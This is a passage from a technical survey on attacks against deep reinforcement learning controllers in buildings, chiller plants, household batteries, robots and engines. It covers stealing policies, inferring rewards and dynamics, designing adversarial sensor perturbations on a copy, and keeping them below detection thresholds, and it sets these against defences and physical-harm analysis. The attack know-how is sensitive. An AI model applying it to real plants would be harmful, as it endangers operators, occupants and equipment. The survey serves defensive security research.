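
An attacker who already knows the state distribution needs no search. To show this, Zhuang and colleagues trained copies of their locomotion policies by behavioural cloning, drawing the queries in five ways:

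- from the real states themselves;
- from normal distributions with each input's true mean and standard deviation, ignoring correlations;
- from a joint normal distribution that included the correlations;
- from smoothed versions of each input's actual distribution, treated independently;
- from a smoothed version of the joint distribution.

They present the results as a chart, without listing the return ratios, and conclude that copying can succeed even with the independent normal distributions.

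Software that standardises readings must store each input's mean and standard deviation, often in a file beside the network. If the engineers calculated these values from normal operation, they are what an attacker needs for the independent normal distributions, which makes the file sensitive. The file is small, with only 100 numbers for 50 inputs. An owner who protects the policy but sends this file to a contractor still discloses a good deal of information.

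Standardising readings before they reach the interface hides the sensor types but makes the policy easier to copy. If the interface accepts raw readings instead, copying is harder, but a successful search may identify some of the sensors.

The owner could instead multiply each input by a secret number and add another, then reverse this behind the interface. This would take almost no computing time, but it would need testing, and a mismatch between the two programs would give the policy false readings. It would hide only some information, because an on/off input would still have only two values, and someone who could also observe the plant could match its daily pattern to the disguised inputs.

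### Recovering a floor plan from a robot's choices

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, studied whether an attacker can recover the dynamics of the training environment, meaning how it responds to each action. In their opening example, a policy had learned to steer around obstacles on a small grid. When the team removed the obstacles, the policy still followed the same path because it had memorised the original map.

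For the main test, the team generated 20 random floor plans of 7 × 7 squares and trained navigation policies on them. Each policy received the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions and could move in one of four directions or stay put. The attacker could query the policy and knew the reward, the possible states and actions, the outer walls and some general rules, such as that inner walls were one square thick. The only thing the attacker did not know was where the inner walls were.

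The attack used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate maps over many rounds. For each map, it trained a new policy and scored how often that policy agreed with the original:

Score = Σ over states s of Δ(π_target(s), π_map(s))

where Δ is 1 if the two policies choose the same action and 0 if they don't. For policies that choose at random, the attacker compares the probabilities of all five actions, and Δ is 1 if they are close enough. The best maps survive to the next round. The rest of the new set comes from combining pairs of good maps and changing a few squares at random.

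The recovered maps were right for 95.83% of squares (about two errors in 49) when the attacker could see the action probabilities, and for 89.55% (about five errors) when only the chosen action was visible. Guessing random maps for a similar time and keeping the best one gave 68.55% and 61.31%, so the policies disclosed a lot about the layout. Even one wrong square could matter a great deal to someone planning a route, because it could be a doorway.

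Most plant controllers return a single command without probabilities, as in the harder case. But a valve position of 37.2% carries more information than a choice among five moves, so the lower figure might understate how much plant policies leak.

### Identifying a robot from a shortlist

Pan and colleagues also gave the attacker a list of possible environments and asked which one a policy had been trained in. For example, the six candidates for Hopper had a light or heavy torso, slippery or rough joints, or weak or strong motors.

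The attacker trains several *shadow policies* in each candidate environment, runs each policy in every candidate and records the mean and variance of its total reward. A simple classifier learns to identify the training environment from these results. The attacker then runs the original policy in every candidate and classifies its results. The team trained 32 policies per candidate, using eight to train the classifier and the other 24 to test it.

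| Task | What varied | Candidates | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso, joints, motors | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% |
| Half-Cheetah | Torso, joints, motors | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| Bipedal Walker | Angular speed of the body | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| TORCS, a driving simulator | Surface friction | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

The classifier needs the whole pattern because a policy does not always perform best where it was trained. For example, one driving policy trained on a normal road performed equally well on rough and very rough roads.

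Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that can cope with many environments would leak less information, since their behaviour would depend less on any one environment. They did not test this as a defence. The idea also conflicts with BCOOLER's design, because daily retraining fitted its networks closely to one plant. A more general controller would probably save less energy there.

### Inferring the training settings

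Chen's team had shown that an attacker can often identify a policy's training algorithm from its actions. *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to hyper-parameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Its attack, HyperInfer, queries the policy with states designed to make differently trained policies act differently, and infers the settings from the policy's actions.

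Accuracy exceeded 90% in cases such as PPO policies for CartPole. CartPole is a favourable case for an attacker because it has only four inputs and two actions, and training many policies for comparison takes little compute. The settings are also less valuable than a good reward or simulator, though they would save a competitor some trial and error and could make an imitation attack more efficient.

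### Recovering the reward despite added noise

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour, but more than one reward always fits. For example, doubling both weights in the hotel's reward, 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy, would leave the best policy unchanged, so an attacker could at most recover the ratio between the weights.

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, used this method to test *differential privacy*, a defence that adds random noise during training. They wanted to know whether the noise stops an attacker from recovering the reward. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs d and d′ and any set of outcomes S,

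Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

In this study the inputs are reward functions, and two are neighbours if they differ by no more than a fixed distance. A small ε means strong privacy. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring the tiny allowance δ, no outcome can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one reward as under its neighbour. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the privacy guarantee is very weak.

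The team built 24 versions of FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 squares to reach a goal. They trained policies with eight privacy methods at nine levels of ε, including one with no noise, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker knew the policy and how the environment responded to actions. The attacker picked the rewards with the smallest total size among those that made the policy's choices clearly better than the alternatives.

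The error in the recovered reward did not depend on the privacy parameter ε. For most of the deep learning methods, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 weakened privacy and cut the noise setting from 94,229 to 1, but the attacker recovered the reward no more accurately. Prakash and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not protect the reward.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because an attack that recovered the reward equally badly at every noise level would give the same flat result. The team's example maps show that the attack recovered some of the reward, including an obstacle and several high-reward areas, but also wrongly marked a dead end as rewarding. A better test would include a case where the noise clearly makes the attack fail.

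This defence also has a more basic limit, because a policy that reliably walks to a goal shows where the goal is, and no privacy method can hide that without making the policy worse. One of the eight methods, which adds noise to the estimated value of each action, earned much lower returns than the others. At a plant, a similar loss could easily exceed the 9% saving that justified BCOOLER at the university campus.

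### From 49 squares to a chiller plant

An attacker can check every position on a 7 × 7 grid, but not every combination of 50 continuous readings. The map attack also trains a new policy for every candidate, which is quick on a small grid. However, the Hopper policy that Zhuang's team copied took about 12 hours to train, and a search might need thousands of candidates.

The shortlist attack is more practical. With six candidate machines and eight shadow policies for each, an attacker would train 48 policies, which would take 24 days on one graphics card at 12 hours per policy. The attacker would also need a good simulator of every candidate machine, which a competing manufacturer might well have.

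These experiments also give the attacker knowledge that is hard to get in practice. Pan's attacker tries to recover the dynamics given the reward, while Prakash's tries to recover the reward given the dynamics. Someone who knows neither cannot run one attack after the other, because each requires the other's result. However, an attacker can find out more about a real plant than about a random grid, since manufacturers publish performance data for their chillers and a visitor can read the model number on the casing.

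### Who is harmed

The owner would lose know-how. The most valuable part is probably the reward function, because finding one that works can take a lot of testing. The hotel team had to remove an energy bonus that made the policy close valves in overheated rooms. A list of sensor types is worth less, because anyone who installs or services the equipment can see which types it uses.

The operator would be more concerned about production levels, because a competitor who knew the average air flow through a factory's compressors could estimate how busy the factory was. The estimates from query attacks seem too rough for this, so intercepted readings and stolen logs are the greater danger. Operators should also ask what happens to a policy trained on their data, because a supplier that used it as the starting point for a competitor's controller could pass on facts about their plant without sharing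 any logs.

The risk to occupants comes mainly from the sensor readings themselves. Minute-by-minute temperatures and valve positions could show when a hotel room was empty, while a policy trained on months of such data reflects typical conditions. Differential privacy is better suited to protecting occupants than to hiding the reward, because training can still learn how the building behaves on average when the noise conceals any one guest's stay. None of the experiments above tested this on building data.

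Joint training creates another way for readings to leak. In *federated* learning, several sites train a shared policy by exchanging gradients, the changes that each site's data would make to the weights, while the raw readings stay on site. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023) describes how an attacker can use those gradients to reconstruct the data behind them. The attacker starts with random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients point in nearly the same direction as the real ones. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2025) studies the same threat. A hotel chain that trained one policy across its buildings this way could expose guests' data even if no readings left the buildings.

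### Computing on encrypted readings

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A plant could send encrypted readings to a cloud service and receive an encrypted command that only the plant can decrypt, so the service would never see the unencrypted readings.

In *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka (2025) distinguish three kinds of homomorphic encryption scheme, each of which limits calculations on encrypted data in a different way. Partial schemes are fast but support only addition or only multiplication. Levelled schemes support both, but only for a limited number of operations. Fully homomorphic schemes have no such limit, but they need a refreshing step called bootstrapping that is currently too slow for many real-time uses.

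Comparing two encrypted numbers is especially awkward, and ordinary reinforcement learning does it constantly to find the best action. Suh and Tanaka avoid this by penalising the policy for departing from a fixed default. The best policy then has an exact formula, and the computer can learn without comparing actions. It stores a value Z = exp(−V/λ) for each state, where V is the lowest expected total cost from that state, including the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. After a step with cost C, it updates the value:

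new Z(s) = (1 − α) · Z(s) + α · exp(−C/λ) · Z(s′)

where s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Once exp(−C/λ) is available in encrypted form, the update needs only addition and multiplication. In a simulated grid world, the encrypted version settled on values with an acceptable error.

The method assumes a finite list of states and a plant that always responds to an action in the same way. A chiller plant meets neither condition because its readings are continuous and the weather changes. Running a trained deep policy under encryption is also difficult because it requires comparisons, which are slow on encrypted data. Many networks use a function that compares its input with zero and returns the larger, and BCOOLER compares up to 100,000 candidate actions for each decision. A small policy with a five-minute cycle might tolerate the delay, but the hydrogen-diesel controller had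 to respond within milliseconds.

Encryption protects the readings from the cloud service, but not from everyone else. The plant has to decrypt each command before a valve can move, so someone inside the plant can still record it. A customer with the right to query the policy can still send states and read the replies, which is all the inference attacks above require. The cloud service can still see when messages arrive, so if the controller stops whenever the factory does, the gaps between messages show the factory's working hours.

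## How a copy helps an attacker mislead the original

An attacker who holds a copy of a controller can practise on it in private and then try to mislead the original. The argument that theft makes such an attack possible has four premises:

1. The attacker has a good enough copy.
2. Inputs that mislead the copy also mislead the original.
3. The attacker can alter what the original senses or commands.
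4. Nobody notices the alteration in time.

All four have to hold in the same attack, but most experiments test only one or two of them.

### Small changes in the right direction

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to a policy's input, chosen to make it act wrongly. A policy with two sensors is enough to show how it works. Suppose a cooling valve opens by

u = 50 + 20·x₁ + 30·x₂

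per cent, where x₁ is the room temperature and x₂ is the chilled-water temperature, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The valve opens further when the water is warmer because warmer water absorbs less heat. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.2, it opens to 54%.

Suppose an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes the command by 2 − 3 = −1 point, to 53%. Lowering both by 0.1 changes it by −2 − 3 = −5 points, to 49%, which is five times the effect.

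The most effective direction in which to change each input depends only on whether its weight is positive or negative. If a policy has n inputs with weights of equal size w and the attacker changes each input by ε in that direction, the effects add up to n·ε·w. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically add up to √n·ε·w. With 50 inputs, the effect of the chosen changes would be about seven times as large as that of random ones.

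A deep network's response to each sensor varies from state to state, so the attacker has to calculate it afresh each time. The *fast gradient sign method* does this in one step:

s′ = s + ε·sign(∇ₛL)

Here s is the true state, s′ is the altered one, and L measures how far the network's output moves from its normal action. The gradient ∇ₛL gives how quickly L rises as each input increases. To calculate it, the attacker needs the network's weights, which can be taken from a copy.

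### Searching without touching the plant

A copy lets an attacker work out how the controller responds to false readings before sending any to the plant. For a controller with 50 inputs, a computer can find the response to a change in each input in one calculation, and repeat this for thousands of hypothetical plant states. Without a copy, the attacker could change one reading at a time on the live controller and watch the commands. With a five-minute cycle, this would take more than four hours, and the plant's state would have changed by the end.

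*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws a similar distinction for whole sequences of alterations. An attacker who knows both the policy and the plant's dynamics can compute the best sequence with standard planning algorithms. Otherwise, the attacker can learn by repeatedly attacking a victim that follows the same policy. At a plant, each attempt would be a real attack. An attacker with a copy of the policy could practise elsewhere, but would also need a simulator to see what the wrong commands would do.

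A copy can also match the original in normal operation and still be useless for this purpose. Suppose the room and water readings in the attacker's recordings always rose and fell together. A copy that learned

u = 50 + 55·x₁ − 5·x₂

would reproduce every recorded command, because both formulas become 50 + 50·x when the two readings are equal. But the copy responds to water temperature in the wrong direction. To close the valve, the attacker would lower x₁ and raise x₂, and the original would open the valve by one point.

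Plant sensor readings tend to change together, for example on hot days, so a close match with recorded commands is weak evidence for the first premise. This should be less of a problem for a copy made through queries, because the attacker can vary each input separately.

### Transfer in CartPole and Pong

An attack *transfers* when it is worked out on the copy and also succeeds on the original. Behzadan and Hsu tested this with the nine CartPole copies they had made from recordings. At each step, they used the fast gradient sign method, with a step size of 0.01, to look for a change to the state that would alter the copy's action. They gave the altered state to the original and counted a transfer if its action changed too. The table gives the average number of transfers in a run of 500 steps.

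| Original's training algorithm | Copy from 5,000 recorded steps | From 2,500 | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

The attack changed the original's action in about a third of all steps when the copy was made from the largest recordings, and in 0.7% to 15% of steps when it was made from the smallest. Attacks therefore transfer better to the original when the copy is made from more data, as Behzadan and Hsu expected.

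The study does not report how often the attack fooled the copy itself, so these figures are not success rates per attempt. It also includes no test of random changes of the same size, which would sometimes flip a CartPole policy's choice because the policy has only two actions. Without that comparison, the study cannot show how much of the success came from having a copy.

Behzadan and Hsu also used the copies to decide when to interfere. They trained a second network to ruin the original's run with as few alterations as possible, using the copy's estimates of how good each action was. On average, it lowered the original's score by 478 to 491 points out of 500 while altering only 6 to 11 states per run. But they assumed that every alteration would make the original take the worst action, and the transfer results suggest that many would fail.

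Attackers with smaller recordings did not consistently need more alterations. For A2C, the number needed fell from 8.5 to 6.2 as the recording shrank from 5,000 steps to 1,000, although the damage was also slightly lower. A rough copy might therefore be good enough for choosing when to attack, even if it is too rough for designing the perturbation.

In their study of extraction, Chen and colleagues used Pong to test whether attacks developed on a copy also work on the original. They generated 1,000 altered inputs from each of the attacker's models and tried them on originals trained with five algorithms. For comparison, they used policies that an attacker had trained with a different algorithm from the original's. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker's model came from the same algorithm family as the original, although PPO policies were generally harder to fool.

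That comparison combines two advantages, knowing the training algorithm and having imitated the original. A policy trained from scratch with the right algorithm would have separated them, but the baselines described did not include one. The team also measured the quality of its copies only in Cart-Pole, so it is unclear how faithful the Pong copies were. The result is better evidence that identifying the algorithm helps an attacker than that a faithful copy does.

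### False readings for a household battery

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) describe a test closer to industrial control in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used CityLearn, a simulator that draws on recorded data from Californian homes. The policy decides each hour how much to charge or discharge one house's battery, to reduce and smooth demand on the electricity grid. Broda-Milian's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), lists the policy's 31 inputs: six for the time, 17 for the weather and eight for the building.

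The team first attacked an original policy with 20 possible actions, using that policy's weights. Each score below is the result divided by the result for the same house without a learned controller, so 0.88 means a saving of 12%.

| Attack | Electricity use | Daily peaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cause any wrong action, method 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Cause any wrong action, method 2 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
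| Cause the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 |

The two milder attacks changed about 99% of the policy's actions but barely increased electricity use, because charging a battery slightly too fast does little harm. Counting changed actions, as was done for CartPole, can therefore greatly exaggerate the damage to a plant with many possible commands. The attack that forced the worst action more than tripled electricity use, but it needed changes to the readings about ten times as large, including temperature errors of several degrees, which would be easy to spot.

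The team's own method tries to make the policy charge the battery when it should discharge it, and vice versa. They tested it on SAC, a policy that can choose any charging rate, and allowed changes of up to 5% of each input's normalised range. The attack reversed 95.7% of decisions, compared with 27% for an ordinary attack of the same size. Electricity use rose to 24% above the level without a controller, compared with 2% for the ordinary attack.

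All these attacks assume full knowledge of the policy. They indicate what someone with a stolen policy file could do, but not how much the theft helps, because there is no comparison with a similar attacker who lacks the file.

In its last experiment, the team trained a copy of the policy on recorded inputs and actions, without knowing how the policy's network was built. One run covers a year of hourly decisions, about 8,760 examples. The team then used the copy to design false readings and fed them to the original. Changes of about 13% of each input's range wiped out the savings of the 20-action policy, and about 6% was enough for SAC. Random noise had no significant effect on electricity use even at 20%.

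Random noise also had to be almost ten times as large to change the 20-action policy's decisions as often. This is good evidence that a copy made from ordinary logs can help an attacker, although it comes from only one battery in a simulated house.

### Reaching the sensors and commands

Stealing a policy does not give the attacker control over its inputs. For example, someone who finds a backup of the plant's logs can train a copy without being able to change live readings.

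Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that altering readings takes less access than taking over the controller, because some communication protocols in energy systems let an intruder on the network modify data in transit. Still, in the building described in *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker must get through other systems, such as cameras, workstations and industrial controllers, to reach the temperature sensors.

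The attacker may also be able to alter only some of the inputs, such as a weather reading but not the controller's internal clock. In the valve example, altering only the room temperature could move the command by two points instead of five. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that an attack could still work without changing the time and solar generation readings. Keeping every altered reading within its normal limits reduced the effect by more than a third, but without that restriction the attack produced obviously impossible readings, such as negative sunlight.

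*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports that an attacker can learn to tamper with commands effectively without a copy of the controller, using data about the actuators and the attacker's own goal. A copy would then mainly help the attacker predict how the controller will react to the tampering.

### Hiding the changes

Broda-Milian and colleagues also looked for the largest attack that would escape statistical detection. They limited most changes to 3% of an input's range, with much stricter limits for a few inputs. An attack using the original's weights still raised SAC's electricity use by nearly 10% within these limits. The best hidden attack on the 20-action policy raised it by 3%.

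The team compared a year of altered readings with the true ones using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a test of whether two sets of data could come from the same source. The altered readings passed, but their changes from one hour to the next failed, with a probability of 0%. The attack calculates each hour's alteration separately, so the altered readings change more from hour to hour than real ones do. Even so, 97.6% of the hourly changes stayed within the normal range, which would make any single false reading hard to identify.

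The study found that changes above 3% were statistically detectable. Attacks designed on a copy needed changes about twice that size to wipe out SAC's savings and about four times that size to wipe out the 20-action policy's. The experiments therefore showed that an attack using the original's weights could stay hidden and that an attack designed on a copy could wipe out the savings, but not that an attack designed on a copy could do both.

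That gap may not last. The attacks on the copy used the fast gradient method, which is weaker than the repeated search used with the original's weights. The detection tests also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, because they compared the altered readings with the true ones. A real operator can compare them only with past data, and the weather and the building's use change from year to year.

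### Harm without a copy

An attacker who can rewrite sensor readings may not need a copy. If the attacker makes a hot room appear cold, almost any cooling controller will reduce the cooling, whether it uses a neural network or a few fixed rules.

*BIoTA Control-Aware Attack Analytics for Building Internet of Things* (2021) describes an attack of this kind using data from the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential test building in Stockholm. The attacker tries to raise energy use by more than 10% by adding one person each to the kitchen and bathroom occupancy readings and subtracting two from the living room reading. The ventilation then supplies the wrong amount of air to each room. The attack works because the controller relies on the number of people in each room, not because of a weakness in a neural network.

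An attacker can also corrupt the data used to tune a controller without having a copy of it. Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, tested this on a digital replica of the same lab and found that subtle changes to the data could seriously degrade a controller tuned with Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, a method that sets a controller from recorded inputs and outputs. The study did not use deep reinforcement learning or alter live readings, so it doesn't measure how much a stolen policy would help an attacker either.

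These cases also show a weakness in the CityLearn comparison, because random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker who understands batteries and could, for example, report an expensive hour as cheap. Broda-Milian and colleagues consider an attacker who replays old readings, but they give no results for it. Their experiment shows that using a copy works better than random noise, but it does not test whether a copy works better than false readings chosen with some knowledge of batteries.

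Crude sabotage doesn't seem to require a copy, since anyone can guess that lower temperature readings will close a cooling valve. A copy is more useful when the attacker has to keep changes to the readings small. It is much harder to guess how a learned policy will respond to small changes in 50 temperatures, flows and on/off signals, and the copy lets an attacker find combinations of changes that stay within the plant's checks.

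A copy can also help an attacker choose when to attack. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which studied policies for five Atari games, observes that attacks are more effective at some moments than at others. Under a limit on switching like BCOOLER's, wrongly turning a chiller off matters far more on a hot afternoon than on a cool night. A copy could show when the original is close to making such a decision, when a very small change to its inputs would be enough to cause it.

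A copy can also help an attacker predict how the original will respond over several steps. If false readings lead the policy to close a valve slightly, the room warms up, and the policy may open the valve again once it receives correct readings. With a copy and a simulator, the attacker can test whether an attack will still work after that correction and whether it will trigger a fallback such as BCOOLER's. The section *When a wrong command causes physical damage* covers whether the resulting commands can break anything.

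None of these advantages is unique to learned controllers. A rule-based controller may be just as predictable to someone who has its manual. Policy theft matters most where the owner relied on the learned policy being hard for outsiders to understand.

### Training against false readings

One way to protect a policy is to train it under attack. *Alternating Training with Learned Adversary* (ATLA) alternates between training a second network to alter the policy's readings and training the policy to cope with them. In CityLearn, it nearly eliminated the effect of attacks by this kind of trained adversary and reduced the added harm from every other attack tested.

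The ATLA policy performed worse than the ordinary policy when nobody was attacking. Because its electricity use started from a higher level, it still used more under the mild attacks that caused any wrong action. ATLA was more useful against attacks designed on a copy. The team's direction-reversing method made those attacks more damaging, but the damage increased less than half as much for the ATLA policy as for the ordinary one. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend ATLA against attackers who have the original's weights, although they think it could make sense for a large energy store whose failure would affect the grid.

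Limiting the policy to a fixed set of actions worked better in the tests. The hidden attack raised the electricity score by 0.025 for a PPO policy with 20 actions, about a quarter of the 0.104 increase for a PPO policy that could choose any charging rate. The 20-action policy performed almost as well as SAC in normal operation.

Rounding the valve command from the earlier example to the nearest ten points has a similar effect. The original command of 54% and the attacked command of 49% would both become 50%, so the attack would do nothing. But if the original command were 56%, the same attack would reduce it to 51%, and rounding would turn that five-point drop into a ten-point drop, from 60% to 50%. Fixed steps block many small attacks but make a few worse, and an attacker with a copy could look for those few. The CityLearn result is encouraging, but it covers only one command, whereas BCOOLER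 issued twelve.

Training can also prepare a policy for altered commands. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that this training sometimes improved performance even without an attack. But the 2020 study in which an attacker learned from actuator data how to tamper with commands found that defending against the attack required both adversarial training and transfer learning, which reuses what a network has learned from an earlier task. Wu and colleagues add that adversarial training typically needs substantial computing resources. A controller retrained every day, like BCOOLER, could need those resources each time.

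### Checking sensors against one another

A plant can also check its readings before the policy uses them. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) describes a system that selects a plausible temperature and passes it to a deep reinforcement learning controller. The system is meant to maintain comfort and save energy when temperature sensors are faulty, and the paper includes deliberate corruption of readings among the threats.

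How much a check helps depends on which relationship it tests. In the KTH example, a check on the total number of people would miss the attack, because the false readings add two people and remove two. A comparison with carbon dioxide levels might catch it. The extra ventilation lowers carbon dioxide in the kitchen and bathroom to the outdoor level, which is suspicious in rooms that supposedly hold more people. To hide this, the attacker would have to alter the carbon dioxide readings too.

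The two-sensor valve example shows the same limitation. If room and water temperatures normally rise and fall together, a check on that relationship would flag an attacker who raised one reading and lowered the other, which moves the valve by only one point. It could miss an attacker who lowered both, which moves the valve by five. An owner should therefore test a proposed check against the changes that most affect the policy, and can use the original network to find them.

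Checking how fast readings change might expose an attack like the one on CityLearn, which caused hourly jumps. But Broda-Milian and colleagues detected those jumps across a whole year of data, and a plant needs a warning much sooner. They also caution that staff may ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms. A controller with 50 inputs and a five-minute cycle receives 14,400 readings a day, so a check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

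## When a wrong command causes physical damage

Whether a wrong command causes physical damage depends on the machine that receives it and on the protections between the controller and that machine. A controller can issue thousands of wrong commands with little effect, as in the milder CityLearn attacks on a simulated battery.

### From a higher bill to an injury

*Lost efficiency* means that the plant still does its job but costs more to run. *Stopped service* means that the plant no longer does its job, although nothing needs replacing. *Gradual wear* shortens a part's life. *Sudden breakage* means that someone has to repair or replace a part, and *injury* is harm to a person.

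| Harm | Cooling plant | Engine | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost efficiency | Water colder than the building needs | More fuel for the same load | Longer path for the same job |
| Stopped service | Chillers shut down and rooms warm up | Misfires stall the engine | A safety stop halts the line |
| Gradual wear | Too many compressor starts | Repeated steep pressure rises | Jerky movements strain the gears |
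| Sudden breakage | Liquid refrigerant enters a compressor | One very steep pressure rise | The arm hits a fixture |
| Injury | Refrigerant escapes into an occupied room | A part bursts near staff | The arm hits or traps someone |

In *Preparing For Emerging Cybersecurity Attacks Against Chillers* (Kurt, 2024), Ali Saidi, an engineering executive at the chiller maker Daikin Applied, says the possible results of an attack include inefficiency, stoppages and mechanical damage. He also acknowledged that there were few examples from heating and cooling. A 2026 attack on a food plant, described below, is a later example.

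The cost does not always rise from one row to the next. For example, a broken compressor with a spare may cost less than a working compressor that stays off overnight in a frozen food store.

### What has to fail

A command usually passes several protections before it can cause damage. The first are the policy's limits, such as the 59 rules that BCOOLER applied to its commands. These limits don't help if an attacker replaces the software or changes a command after the software sends it. False sensor readings can also make a harmful command look acceptable.

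The local controller carries out the command only within limits that the manufacturer or installer has set. This protection fails if someone edits the limits or switches the equipment to manual mode. An interlock may provide backup, but it is much weaker if it reads the same falsified sensor as the policy or if an intruder can change its threshold over the network.

Mechanical protection works without software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when pressure overcomes the spring, even if an attacker has logged in to the control system, but it protects only against the hazard it was designed for. A human operator can often stop the plant by hand, provided that the screens show accurate readings and there is enough time.

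Having several protections helps most when they fail independently. If three protections each fail once in 100 demands, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million demands. If one login can be used to edit all three, an intruder who has it can defeat them together, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

A faulty policy alone can make the plant less efficient, because the limits, interlocks and mechanical protection after it all permit wasteful commands. Service often stops because a protection worked. For example, an interlock that shuts down an overheating compressor prevents breakage but also stops the cooling. An attacker who only wants to stop the plant can therefore do so by triggering the interlocks. Sudden breakage usually happens only if the limits and the interlock fail or are missing, and the mechanical protection does not cover that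 hazard. For someone to be injured, they must also be within reach of the machine or whatever escapes from it.

Wear is different because every protection can work as designed while it happens.

### Compressors and warm water

A bad temperature target from BCOOLER would mostly waste energy or make people uncomfortable. The lowest water temperature it is allowed to set, 40°F, is eight degrees above freezing, and the highest, 52°F, might leave rooms too warm on a hot day.

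Commands that start and stop machines can do more harm. An electric motor draws a surge of current as it starts, unless a soft starter or variable-speed drive limits the current. The surge heats the windings, and a motor that restarts repeatedly has too little time to cool. BCOOLER's two-hour limit on switching chillers guarded against this, as long as nobody bypassed it.

A compressor can also break if it takes in liquid, because it is built to compress gas and liquid barely compresses. The commands that Luo and colleagues describe, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, act outside the refrigerant circuit. A learned controller that directly controlled refrigerant valves would be a much more serious target.

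If the cooling stops, the amount of water in the system largely determines how long staff have to react. Suppose a loop holds 100 cubic metres of water and the building adds 1 megawatt of heat. Warming the water by 1°C takes about 420 megajoules, which the building adds in seven minutes, so staff have 35 minutes before the water is 5°C too warm. With a tenth of the water, they have three and a half minutes, which is less than one of BCOOLER's five-minute cycles.

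### Speed and force in robots

A robot can injure someone with one movement. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed. The average force of a collision is roughly that energy divided by the arm's stopping distance.

A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms moving at 1 metre a second carries 5 joules of energy. If it stops within 1 centimetre, the average force is 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. At 2 metres a second, the energy is 20 joules and the average force over the same distance is 2,000 newtons. If the motors keep pushing, the force is greater.

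Halving the speed cuts the force of an impact to a quarter, so a speed limit enforced outside the policy is a very effective protection. However, it does not control where the arm goes, and a slow arm can still trap a hand against a fixture. A robot that works near people therefore also needs a limit on force or a way to detect them.

A fence with a switch that cuts power to the motors when the gate opens works regardless of what the policy does. It does not protect a technician who is already inside, or anyone at a site where staff have taped the switch shut to save time.

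None of the robot studies in earlier sections measured how often a misled policy would hit someone, so the claim that one could injure people is based on mechanics, not on experiments with stolen policies.

### An engine that learned behind a safety monitor

At 1,500 revolutions a minute, a four-stroke engine completes a cycle every 80 milliseconds. An operator cannot intervene between one bad injection and the next, so any protection has to be automatic.

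In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (2025), Bedei, Koch and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University built such a protection and let a policy learn on a real engine with it in place. The half-litre, single-cylinder research engine ran on homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI), in which the mixture of fuel and air ignites by itself when compressed. The engine traps some hot exhaust gas to warm the next charge, so one poor cycle can spoil the one after it.

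The two main combustion problems are pressure that rises too fast, which can damage mechanical parts, and misfires, in which the fuel fails to burn properly. A misfire does no direct harm but interrupts the run. Bedei and colleagues warn that a single unsuitable command can severely damage the engine.

The policy received eight values, including the previous cycle's load, heat release, combustion timing and steepest pressure rise. It set the injection durations for petrol and ethanol, and the valve timing that determines how much exhaust gas stays in the cylinder. The hydrogen-diesel policy had learned in a model of its engine, but here the team considered the available models too inaccurate, so the policy had to learn by trial and error on the real engine.

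Nobody knew the limits of safe commands in advance, so an automatic test program mapped them over 68,000 cycles. It started from safe commands and moved outwards in fixed directions until the pressure rose by more than 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, or the engine fell too far short of the requested load. Because the limits depend on the previous cycle, the program sorted cycles into classes, for example by when half the fuel had burned, and kept separate limits for each class.

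During learning, the monitor compared every proposed command with this map. It scaled the three settings to a common range, measured how far the proposal lay from the safe starting point, and calculated the furthest permitted distance from the limits in the nearest mapped directions:

R_safe = 0.15 + Σ w_l · R_l

R_l is the recorded limit in direction l. The weight w_l is larger for directions close to the proposal and for limits that the test program had refined more often. The tolerance of 0.15 let the policy make small violations and learn from them.

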